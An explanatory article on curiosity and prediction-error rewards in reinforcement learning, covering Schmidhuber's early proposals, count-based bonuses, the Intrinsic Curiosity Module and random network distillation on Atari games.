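# Curiosity and prediction-error rewards computed from an agent's own learned world model

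## Rewards an agent computes from its own predictions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. In most applications a person decides what earns the reward, such as points in a video game or the distance a robot has covered. Researchers call such a reward extrinsic. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one that the agent computes for itself, using only what it has observed in its own lifetime. The best-known kind is curiosity, in which the agent earns a reward when its prediction of what would happen next is wrong.

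The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from psychology. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, introduce the distinction with a student who does his mathematics homework because he finds it interesting and a classmate who does it for the grade. They then give a more technical distinction. An extrinsic reward comes from a fixed function of the environment, regardless of the agent's history. For example, a game gives the same points for a key on the first pickup and on the thousandth. An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's history, which explains most of its peculiar behaviour.

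### Policies, returns and sparse rewards

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It takes the current state of the environment and gives an action, or a probability for each possible action; a commuter who takes the tram unless it is dry enough to cycle is following one. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

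$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that lies a hundred steps ahead adds about 0.37 to the return. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it adds less than 0.00003, and the agent might as well be blind to it.

All this works when rewards arrive often enough for the agent to tell a better policy from a worse one. Suppose the first point in a game requires twenty particular moves in a row, with four moves available each time. An agent that moves at random has about one chance in a trillion of finding the sequence on a given try, and until it does, every policy it tries scores zero. This is the problem of sparse reward, and the standard example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Most published agents averaged close to zero on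 it when Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) studied it in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. Sun, Qian and Miao (2022), in *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity*, point out that continuous feedback is also often expensive or infeasible to obtain in navigation and robotic manipulation.

Intrinsic reward gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. The usual recipe adds the two rewards together:

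$$r_t = r_t^{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{int}}$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much the agent's intrinsic reward counts relative to the task's extrinsic reward. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent learns only from the task's reward. Designers can also drop the extrinsic reward, as several of the best-known experiments do, so that the agent explores without a task. When both rewards are used, the designer has to tune $\beta$. A weight that is too high makes the agent explore at the expense of the task, while one that is too low leaves it relying mostly on chance to find the task's reward, which is extremely unlikely to work when rewards are sparse. A weight that works early in training may also be wrong later, because the size of the intrinsic reward changes as the agent learns.

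### What the agent predicts, and two ways of being wrong

An agent needs an expectation before it can be surprised. A learned world model provides one by predicting what will follow from the agent's actions. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out actions there first. A driver who brakes early on a wet road is using such a model.

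A neural network usually turns each camera image into a representation before the world model uses it. A representation is a vector of numbers, also called features, that keeps some of the information in the image and drops the rest. The choice of representation matters because the model's predictions can only be wrong about the information the representation keeps.

Prediction error is the distance between the prediction and the observation. Someone who expects a suitcase to weigh 20 kilograms and finds that it weighs 5 is wrong by 15 kilograms. For vectors, the usual measure is the squared distance $\lVert \hat\phi_{t+1} - \phi_{t+1} \rVert^2$, where $\phi_{t+1}$ is the representation of the agent's next observation and $\hat\phi_{t+1}$ is the model's prediction of it.

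Prediction error can come from two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data would remove. A visitor to an unfamiliar kitchen does not know which drawer holds the spoons, but the error falls to zero once the visitor has looked. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, such as the toss of a fair coin, and no amount of data removes it. If heads is coded as 1 and tails as 0, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. An agent cannot tell from prediction error alone which kind of uncertainty produced it, so an agent rewarded for error may settle beside a source of randomness that it can never learn to predict (the noisy-TV problem).

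A reward based on prediction error is non-stationary, meaning that the same event earns different amounts at different times in training. The reward usually shrinks as the agent's model learns to predict the event. This complicates learning because the agent estimates how good a state is from rewards it received there earlier, and those rewards may be out of date by the time it acts on the estimate.

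### Schmidhuber's two proposals of 1991

At the start of the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, proposed rewarding the controller, the part of the system that chooses actions, whenever the world model's predictions failed to match reality. His first proposal appeared in print as *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), though a later review, Schmidhuber (2010), dates the method to 1990. Under this rule, the controller would learn to bring about situations that the model predicted badly. But the model trains on those same situations, so its predictions there usually improve, the reward falls, and the controller moves on to parts of the environment that are still unpredictable. Schmidhuber called the falling reward boredom, though in the machine it is only a decreasing number.

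He identified a flaw in his own proposal in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, a conference paper from the same year. If an environment has some randomness, the controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable. The model's predictions keep failing there, so the controller keeps receiving reward even though the model can't be expected to improve. He also objected that some parts of an environment are merely hard to learn, and a sensible learner would start with the easy parts. Doing so requires an estimate of how much further learning would improve the model.

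He fixed this by rewarding improvement in the model instead of its error. He added a confidence module, which learns how reliable the world model's predictions are for each kind of input. It can do this by recording how often the model has been wrong on that input before, or by training a network to predict the size of the error. At each step the controller acts, the world model predicts and then adjusts to what happened, and then the confidence module adjusts. The reward for the step is any external reward plus the change in estimated reliability, an early form of what is now called learning progress. Coin tosses give no reward in the long run under this rule, because the model's reliability on them stops changing.

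Schmidhuber tested the idea in an artificial two-dimensional world of 100 states, where some of its reactions were random and some deterministic. The world model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the curious system soon found the states where the model could still improve and concentrated on them. The result is encouraging, but he compared the new reward only with random search, not with his earlier one, and 100 states is very few.

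### Counting visits

There is a simpler way to reward an agent for going where it knows little, and it needs no predictions of the future at all: count. Sutton was rewarding recency as early as 1990, as *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) records, so that actions the agent had not tried for a while became more attractive. The version with the best-known guarantee is that of Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*. For each pair of a state and an action, their algorithm keeps the number $n$ of times the agent has taken that action there, and adds a bonus of

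$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The bonus uses a square root because an average of $n$ independent samples typically misses the true value by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the bonus shrinks at the same rate as the agent's uncertainty. The table shows the bonus for $\beta = 1$. Its third column gives a margin of error for the average reward, calculated from one of Strehl and Littman's bounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, the measured average has a 95% probability of being within this margin of the true average.

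| Visits $n$ | Bonus $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 95% margin on the average reward | For comparison, $1/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

After one visit, the margin is wider than the whole range of possible rewards, so the agent knows almost nothing. The bonus falls to half after four visits and to a tenth after a hundred. Strehl and Littman proved that, with high probability, an agent using this bonus acts close to optimally on all but a limited number of steps. The last column shows a similar bonus that lacks this guarantee. Bellemare and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Kolter and Ng that no bonus falling as fast as $1/n$ can carry such a guarantee, because the agent stops exploring too soon. Bellemare and colleagues show that this also rules out bonuses proportional to information gain, which measures how far an observation shifts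 the agent's beliefs.

Strehl and Littman's 2008 proof relies on a limit on updates that is relevant to non-stationary rewards generally. The version of the algorithm they analysed stops updating after a set number of visits to each state-action pair, which fixes the bonus from then on. They imposed the limit mainly because a policy that keeps changing is hard to analyse. In their experiments, the algorithm did better with a very high limit or none.

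Counting breaks down when states rarely repeat. Two frames of a video game almost never match pixel for pixel, so nearly every count is zero and everything looks equally new. Bellemare and colleagues got round this with a density model, a model that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens seen so far. They compare the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, $\rho$, with the probability just afterwards, $\rho'$, and ask what visit count would explain the rise:

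$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If the probability of a screen goes from 0.04 to 0.0495, its "pseudo-count" is 4, as if the agent had seen that screen four times in a hundred. The pseudo-count replaces the real count in the bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, the resulting agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames.

When a learned density model supplies the count, the reward for an event can change while the agent is doing something else, which could not happen with a table of real counts. In a test on the game Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the researchers had the agent alternate between long spells of waiting and long spells of walking. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side rose slowly during a spell in which the chicken never left the start, because screens showing the chicken at the start and at the far side have features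 in common.

### Three families

Researchers have since proposed dozens of intrinsic rewards. Keller and colleagues compare 24 of them and sort them by what each one measures. Curiosity methods reward the error, uncertainty, or improvement of the agent's predictions. Entropy methods reward visits to regions the agent has rarely visited, so that it reaches many different states. Competency methods reward control, meaning that different choices by the agent reliably lead to different outcomes. One example is empowerment, which measures how much influence the agent's actions can have on its future states.

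In a house it partly knows, a household robot with a curiosity reward goes to a cupboard whose contents its model predicts wrongly. With an entropy reward, it goes to the attic, where it has rarely been, even if nothing there is surprising. With a competency reward, it stays near the panel of light switches, because each switch has a different and consistent effect.

The boundaries between these families are loose, and Keller and colleagues offer the scheme only as a way of organising the field. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses the same three families. The older benchmark *URLB* (2021) has three close parallels, called knowledge-based, data-based and competence-based. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses only two, knowledge and competence. It classes bonuses for novel states as knowledge, whereas a count bonus would be an entropy method under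 Keller and colleagues' definitions. What a method measures is a better guide to how it will fail than its label, since an agent that seeks error and an agent that seeks empty regions fail in different situations.

### The loop

Any reinforcement-learning agent gathers its own training data, which Amin and colleagues single out as what separates it from other kinds of machine learning. An agent that sees only part of its environment learns only about that part. With intrinsic reward, the data also affect the reward. The policy gathers data, the data train the model, the model sets the reward, and the reward trains the policy, which then gathers different data. The intrinsic reward for a given event therefore changes as the agent learns, while a game score for that event stays the same.

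Now suppose the same robot is rewarded for prediction error. When it enters the kitchen, its model predicts badly, and the high reward trains the policy to go back. After several visits, the model has learned the kitchen, the reward there has fallen, and the policy shifts towards the hall. If the model then trains mostly on the hall, it may forget some of what it learned about the kitchen, and the reward there will rise again.

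Keller and colleagues built their comparison so that an intrinsic reward could affect the world model only through the agent's choice of experience. To do this, they blocked the training signal that would otherwise pass from the reward module back into the model. The same loop between model and policy recurs in systems from the curiosity agents of 2017 to the language models that researchers were rewarding through their own activations in 2026. The role of the model can be filled by a network that predicts the next frame, a memory of past states, or a probe that reads a concept off a network's internal activity. In each case, the policy can earn more reward either by finding experience that improves the model or by finding inputs on which the model gives a high reading for some other reason, and the training algorithm reinforces both.

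## The Intrinsic Curiosity Module and its test in 54 environments

An agent that learns a video game from the screen receives a grid of pixels at every step. The simplest curiosity reward would be the error in predicting the next grid, but this error is a poor measure of what the agent still has to learn. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives an outdoor version of the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent watching leaves move in a breeze keeps earning reward for their movement, even though the leaves don't affect anything it does.

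Pixel error also weights things by the area they cover. Suppose leaves fill half of a 42 × 42 image, and the model is wrong by 0.1 on each of those 882 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The squared errors add up to about 8.8. If a six-pixel key unexpectedly vanishes, it adds at most 6, even though the key matters far more to the game.

Pathak and colleagues measured prediction error in learned features. They sorted everything that can change an observation into things the agent controls, things it can't control but that affect it (such as a vehicle with another driver), and things it can't control that don't affect it (such as moving leaves). Good features for curiosity would cover the first two groups and exclude the third. Rewarding learning progress, as Schmidhuber had proposed, was another possible remedy, but in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure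 it.

### How the module computes its reward

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) consists of three neural networks that train while the agent plays. One of them, the encoder, turns each observation into a vector of 288 features, $\phi_t$. Each observation is a stack of four successive greyscale frames, so it captures movement.

The inverse model receives the features from before and after a step and predicts which action the agent took in between. The agent already knows the right answer, so nobody has to label any data. When there is a fixed list of actions, the loss is

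$$L_I = -\log p(a_t \mid \phi_t, \phi_{t+1})$$

where $a_t$ is the action the agent actually took. With four actions, a model that guesses blindly gives each a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. If it gives the right action a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The training signal passes back through the inverse model into the encoder, which learns to keep whatever information helps to tell the actions apart. Features obtained this way are called inverse-dynamics features.

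The forward model works in the other direction. It takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi_{t+1}$, with the loss

$$L_F = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat\phi_{t+1} - \phi_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

The intrinsic reward is the same squared distance with a scaling factor $\eta$ in front:

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\lVert \hat\phi_{t+1} - \phi_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Training pushes the forward model to make this distance small and the policy to make it large. Pathak and colleagues write the whole problem as a single objective:

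$$\min_{\theta_P,\theta_I,\theta_F} \; -\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] + (1-b)\,L_I + b\,L_F$$

The parameters are $\theta_P$ for the policy, $\theta_I$ for the encoder and inverse model, and $\theta_F$ for the forward model. The reward $r_t$ is the sum of the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. In the paper, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $b$ (written there as $\beta$) is 0.2, so the inverse loss is weighted four times as heavily as the forward loss.

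The inverse loss also rules out the trivial solution in which the encoder gives every observation the same features. This would make the forward model's predictions perfect and the reward zero everywhere, but the inverse model would have to guess the action without any information from the observations, so its loss would be high.

In practice, the policy can raise the reward only by choosing different actions. The objective as written would also allow the forward model to raise it by predicting worse, but the algorithm that trains the policy treats each reward as a constant and passes no training signal from it to the forward model.

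### Why the encoder should ignore the leaves, and when it doesn't

Moving leaves don't help the inverse model infer whether the agent stepped left or right, so training doesn't push the encoder to include them in its features. If the features omit the leaves, their motion doesn't add to the forward model's prediction error, and the agent gets no reward for watching them.

This argument has several gaps. The inverse loss gives the encoder no incentive to represent leaves, but it doesn't penalise it for doing so. An encoder starts with random weights, so its features initially depend on every part of the image, and training removes their dependence on irrelevant parts only where those parts interfere with predicting the action.

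The features can also leave out things that matter. Pathak and colleagues wanted them to cover things like a car coming towards the agent, but the car's movement is as little help in working out the agent's last action as the movement of the leaves. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, a follow-up on which Pathak also worked, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) list as a possible weakness that the features may omit important things the agent can't immediately affect. The features may omit delayed effects for the same reason. If a switch opens a door ten steps later, the door's opening doesn't help identify the action the agent takes at that moment.

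Predicting one action is often so easy that a network can leave out useful information, even about things the agent does control. In *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration*, Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2023) note that a network can often identify the action from a small local cue, such as how one object shifts between two frames. It can do this without representing where the agent is or which landmarks it has passed, although exploration depends on both.

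Finally, the agent can control some sources of randomness. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning with inverse-dynamics features.

### Doom and Super Mario

Pathak and colleagues first tested the module in VizDoom, a research platform built on the 3D shooter Doom. The map had nine rooms connected by corridors, and the agent could move forward, move left, move right or do nothing. It had 2,100 steps to find a vest, and received a reward of 1 if it did and nothing otherwise. They varied the difficulty by changing where the agent started. In the easiest setting, it started at random in one of 17 places, some of them near the vest. In each of the other two, it always started in the same room, which was 270 steps from the vest by the best route in one setting and 350 in the other.

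The table shows average scores from the 270-step start. A score of 100% means the agent always finds the vest. A3C and TRPO are standard algorithms for training a policy. VIME adds an intrinsic reward for gaining information about how the environment works.

| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 0% | 0% |
| TRPO | 26.0% | 0% |
| TRPO with VIME | 46.1% | 27.1% |
| A3C with ICM | 100% | 100% |

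The comparison with plain A3C best isolates the effect of the curiosity reward, since nothing else differs. VIME ran on a different base algorithm, and its results came from another group's work.

Pathak and colleagues also built a version of the module that predicted pixels. It did about as well as ICM when the agent started 270 steps from the vest and saw the same wall textures at the start of every episode. From 350 steps, neither it nor plain A3C ever found the vest, while ICM reached a perfect score in 66% of runs. They ran each algorithm three times, so 66% probably means two runs out of three.

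To test the argument about leaves, they replaced 40% of the image with white noise. ICM still got a perfect score when the agent started 270 steps from the vest, while the pixel version did much worse than it had without the noise. This is good evidence that the encoder can filter out noise, but this noise was easy to filter because it stayed in one region of the screen and had nothing to do with the agent's actions. In another check, they replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, and no agent reached the vest.

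In Super Mario Bros., the agent learned to get through more than 30% of the first level without any extrinsic reward, dodging and killing enemies on the way. A pit at 38% of the level stopped it, because jumping the pit takes a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that always falls in never sees the far side, so it never earns the reward that would teach it to jump.

They then tried the policy from Level 1 on the next two levels, both unchanged and after further training with curiosity alone. The table gives the average distance covered. For comparison, the agent covered 711 on Level 1.

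| | Level 1 policy, unchanged | After 1.5M more training iterations | New agent, 1.5M iterations | New agent, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 31.9 | 466 | 399.7 | 455.5 (3.5M) |
| Level 3 | 319.3 | 97.5 | 11.8 | 42.2 (5M) |

On Level 2, which has a different colour scheme, the old policy was nearly useless at first but recovered with training. On Level 3, more training made it worse. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent soon reached a point it could not pass. The forward model had already learned most of what came before that point, so the reward was almost zero, and the policy gradually deteriorated as it trained on that reward. They compare this to boredom. Training on a curiosity reward can therefore also destroy a skill the agent learned from that reward.

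### Four feature spaces and three requirements

The 2017 experiments covered two games. Burda and colleagues extended them to 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong and two 3D mazes. In the main experiments, the agents trained on curiosity alone, and the researchers used the game score only to measure what they had learned. The reward was surprisal, $-\log p(\phi_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)$, where $x_t$ is the observation, $a_t$ is the action, and $p$ is the probability the forward model assigns to the next features, $\phi_{t+1}$. If that probability is a bell curve of fixed width, surprisal is again the squared prediction error, apart from constants.

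"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" sets out three requirements for choosing features. They should be compact, with few dimensions and little irrelevant detail, so that the forward model can learn them. They should be sufficient, since the agent gets no reward for exploring anything they leave out. They should also be stable, because an agent learns poorly from a reward that keeps changing.

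The study compared four kinds of features. The first was the raw pixels. The second came from a network with random weights that never trained. The third was ICM's inverse-dynamics features. The fourth came from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress an image into a short code from which another network can rebuild it. Burda and colleagues rated them as follows:

| | Pixels | Random | Inverse dynamics | VAE |
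|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | No | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| Sufficient | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Stable | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of the four is certain to meet all three requirements. Training an encoder in advance and then freezing it could solve this, but only with suitable training images. An agent that moves at random stays near its starting point, so an encoder trained on the images it collects may fail on the rest of the game.

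### A reward that moves because the encoder moved

Burda and colleagues identify two sources of non-stationarity in this kind of reward. The forward model improves as it trains, which is how curiosity about a familiar event is supposed to wear off, and the features change as the encoder trains. They regard the first as inherent to the method and the second as something to minimise.

A small example shows what the second does. Suppose an agent pushes a crate from the 1-metre mark to the 3-metre mark, and the encoder has a single feature, the crate's position multiplied by a weight $w$. At first $w = 1$, so the feature is 1 before the push and 3 after it. The forward model has learned that a push adds 2, so its prediction is exactly right and the reward is zero.

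The agent then spends time in another room, where the encoder's training raises $w$ to 1.5 and later to 2. The forward model stays frozen to isolate the effect of this change, and $\eta = 2$, so the reward equals the squared error.

| Encoder weight $w$ | Feature before | Predicted feature after | Actual feature after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
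| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The crate, the push and the forward model are the same in every row, but an agent that returned to the crate would still earn a reward for it, and the policy would learn to push it again. In the real module, the forward model keeps training and would learn the new numbers, but it has to do this after every change in the encoder.

The reward can drift even when the forward model keeps up with changes in the encoder. If the prediction is off by 0.5 when $w = 1$, the same proportional error at $w = 2$ is 1, and the reward rises from 0.25 to 1. Burda and colleagues corrected for changes of scale by dividing the rewards by a running estimate of how widely the returns vary. This works if all rewards grow together, but not if a change in the encoder raises the reward in one room and lowers it in another.

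Later work suggests that such corrections are essential. Yuan, Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *RLeXplore*, tested eight kinds of intrinsic reward and found that almost all of them needed some form of reward normalisation for the agents to explore. They also tried training the reward networks less often than the policy, at 50%, 10% and 1% of the usual rate. No rate was best across methods and environments, so training the encoder more slowly is not a general fix for drift.

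Drift also affects rewards that use no forward model. Saade and colleagues reward an agent for reaching places with a low visit count, and store each count with a point in feature space. When the encoder changes, observations may no longer land near a point with a high count, and that point then wastes memory. They let all counts decay slowly, so that new points eventually replace those without recent visits.

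### Random features against learned ones

Pixels did badly in every environment tested. VAE features were somewhat unstable and did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features, so Burda and colleagues used the latter two for most of the study.

Random features did surprisingly well. Agents that used them scored higher than an agent acting at random in 70% of the Atari games, compared with 75% for agents that used inverse-dynamics features. For most of training, the shares were about 67% and 71%. Inverse-dynamics features beat random features in only 55% of the games. Burda and colleagues think random features did well partly because they are stable, which gives the forward model a fixed target. They also suspect that the games are visually simple enough for a random network to preserve the important information.

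Learned features transferred better to a new level of Super Mario. After training on the first level, agents with either kind of features had a head start on a second level with the same daytime colours. On a level with night-time colours, only the agent with inverse-dynamics features benefited from earlier training. One game and two pairs of levels are weak evidence for a general advantage, and Burda and colleagues call for more tests.

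### Why curiosity raised the score

In most of the games, the score went up as the agents trained, even though it wasn't part of their reward. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Each brick knocked out earns points and leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life resets the wall to a pattern the agent has seen many times. Burda and colleagues suggest that scores rose because game designers tend to put new things where the player makes progress, so an agent that looks for novelty often scores points.

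A curious agent can also score well simply by staying alive. In reinforcement learning, the agent normally receives a signal when an episode ends, and no reward after that. Prediction error is never negative, so an agent can collect more of it by making the episode last. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that survives indefinitely has a return of 100, while one that dies after ten steps has less than 10. Burda and colleagues note that a constant reward for being alive is enough for a high score in some games, such as Breakout, so the end-of-episode signal reveals part of the real objective.

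Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal, so death became an ordinary transition to the start of a new game, and the agent's expected reward carried on past it. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because the start of the game was familiar and gave little reward. Burda and colleagues say that earlier experiments without extrinsic reward had neglected the effect of this signal. That casts some doubt on the 2017 Mario result, since ending the episode at death could account for part of the agent's skill at dodging enemies.

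In other games, maximising the curiosity reward did not maximise the score. In Pong against the computer, the episodes kept getting longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising the number of times the ball bounced. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the emulator reached a limit, began to cycle through random background colours and stopped responding to their actions. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent scored worse than one that acted at random. Beating random play is also easy, so the 70% and 75% figures are better evidence of the direction in which curiosity pushes an agent than of how well it plays.

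Scaling up training got a curious agent past the pit in Super Mario. With a different policy-training algorithm, about 100 times as much training and 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the agent, which used random features, discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

### How the claims have held up

Both papers also proposed using curiosity to help agents find sparse extrinsic rewards. Burda and colleagues tested this in a 3D maze with nine rooms and a single reward at the goal. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. They also tested five Atari games with sparse rewards and reported that curiosity improved scores in four, but they ran each setting only three times and didn't see a large difference overall. With curiosity, the average score rose from 1,783 to 2,505 in Montezuma's Revenge but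 fell from 5,020 to 3,037 in Private Eye.

A broader test was less favourable. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, gave ICM and several other bonuses the same base agent, Rainbow, and the same 200 million frames of play. The baseline was $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates best but picks one at random on a small share of steps. The bonuses clearly helped in Montezuma's Revenge, where the researchers had tuned them. On the other hard games, they found no visible difference from the baseline, and on easy games ICM only matched it. They suspect that earlier progress on the hard games had come from better base agents. The result is evidence against the idea that adding ICM to a good agent will generally make it better at a task, but it doesn't contradict what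 Burda and colleagues found with curiosity alone, because these agents also received the game's score.

Implementation may account for some of ICM's disappointing results. In a grid world where the agent must use a key to open a door, earlier work reported that ICM solved 0% of episodes, while Yuan and colleagues' version solved 60%. On a smaller grid, the figures were 20% and 83%. Because two versions of the same method can differ this much, any single ranking of curiosity rewards is hard to trust, even one in which ICM does well.

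The most lasting idea is that the choice of features determines what a curious agent explores. Random features led to a separate method, in which the agent predicts the output of a fixed random network. ICM's way of learning features has a more mixed record. In Keller and colleagues' comparison, it produced an average gain of 12.8%, compared with 17.7% for plain prediction error on features the world model already had. But inverse-dynamics features remain useful for ignoring distractions that the agent can't control. Saade and colleagues used them in 2023 for Pitfall!, an Atari game whose screen keeps changing even when the player stands still.

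Saade and colleagues changed how the encoder trains for 3D tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Their network still predicts an action, but from a longer sequence of observations and actions with parts hidden at random. To fill the gaps, the encoder has to keep information that connects distant moments, such as the agent's location. On eight such tasks, the new features outperformed the one-step version with both exploration rewards the researchers tried.

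## Random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge

The random features in the 54-environment study suggested a way to reward novelty without predicting the future. If a network with random weights gives a stable description of the screen, an agent can try to predict that description from the same screen, and its error indicates how new the screen is. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a method, random network distillation (RND), and tested it mainly on Montezuma's Revenge.

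### Why random play fails

Even the first room of the game requires a long sequence of correct moves. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists them: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down a second ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy, and climb another ladder to the key that gives the first points. The player then has to go back and open one of two doors, as Bellemare and colleagues describe. The game has two more levels of 24 rooms after the first level. DQN, an influential Atari agent from 2015, scored zero after 200 million frames with $\epsilon$-greedy exploration.

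According to Burda and colleagues, random play reaches the key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the first room once every few million. Good agents can learn from these rare successes and reach about 2,500 points without any exploration bonus, a little over half the human average of 4,753. To get further, they have to find each new reward by chance, and *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that even optimal play can leave hundreds of steps between rewards. Bellemare and colleagues' agent saw 15 rooms in 50 million frames with a count bonus, but only two without it.

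### Predicting a random network

RND uses two neural networks that both take a screen as input and give a vector of numbers as output. The target network $f$ starts with random weights and never trains. The predictor network $\hat f$ trains on the screens the agent visits, and learns to give the same output as the target. The intrinsic reward for reaching observation $x_{t+1}$ is the error that remains:

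$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \lVert \hat f(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The target's output means nothing in itself, but the error in predicting it tends to be low on familiar screens and high on unfamiliar ones, because a network usually predicts better on inputs that resemble its training examples. The table gives an example with three outputs.

| Screen | Target output | Predictor output | Reward |
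|---|---|---|---|
| First room, seen thousands of times | (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) | (0.7, −0.3, 0.6) | 0.02 |
| New room, first visit | (−0.6, 0.9, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) | 1.64 |
| Same new room, after many visits | (−0.6, 0.9, 0.2) | (−0.5, 0.7, 0.2) | 0.05 |

The RND reward in the new room is 82 times the reward in the first room at the start, but only 2.5 times later. The target network's output for the new room stays the same throughout, so RND avoids the drift that a changing encoder causes in ICM. The reward is still non-stationary because the predictor learns.

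A predictor could in principle copy the target so well that the error vanished everywhere, even in rooms the agent had never entered. Burda and colleagues tested for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on zeros and one other digit, mixed in varying proportions. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as it trained on more examples of that digit, so the error tracked familiarity. They concluded that ordinary training doesn't make the predictor generalise well enough to cause this problem, though later work has qualified that conclusion.

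### Where prediction error comes from

Burda and colleagues separate four causes of prediction error. Only a lack of similar training data makes the error a good measure of novelty.

| Cause of the error | Useful for exploration? | With a fixed random target |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor has seen few similar examples | Yes | Remains |
| The thing to predict is random | No | Gone, because the same input always has the same answer |
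| The predictor lacks information or is too simple to fit the answer | No | Gone, if the predictor is able to represent the target |
| Training has not found the best fit | No | Remains |

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* tested this analysis by changing only what the agent had to predict. Instead of predicting random features of the current screen, the predictor had to use the current screen and the action to predict those of the next screen. With this change, the agent averaged 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, against 8,152 for RND, and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game repeated the previous action with a probability of 25% ("sticky actions"), so an agent at the edge of a room couldn't know whether its next step would take it across. The prediction error at the boundary therefore never went away. RND gives little reward there because both rooms are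 familiar.

OpenAI called RND immune to the noisy-TV problem in a blog post. That is fair for random moves between familiar screens, but not for static that looks different every time.

In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that for infinitely wide networks that have finished training, RND's expected squared error equals the variance of a deep ensemble, apart from a factor of 2. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random weights, and their disagreement is a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This is good theoretical support for RND, but a real predictor has limited width and never finishes training, because the agent keeps reaching new screens.

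### Normalising observations and rewards

According to OpenAI, seemingly small details made the difference between an agent that never left the first room and one that could pass the first level. One such detail was the scale of the observations. The target network's weights are fixed, so it can't adapt to its inputs, and if they have the wrong scale, its output may hardly differ from one screen to the next. Burda and colleagues subtracted a running mean from each input, divided the result by a running standard deviation, and clipped it to between −5 and 5. They used a random agent to get the initial statistics. Yuan and colleagues later found that RND agents got zero reward in Super Mario Bros. unless observations were normalised with running statistics.

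This means the target is not quite fixed. As the agent finds new rooms, the running statistics change, so the target network receives different numbers for the same screen and produces a different output. The effect should shrink as the statistics settle.

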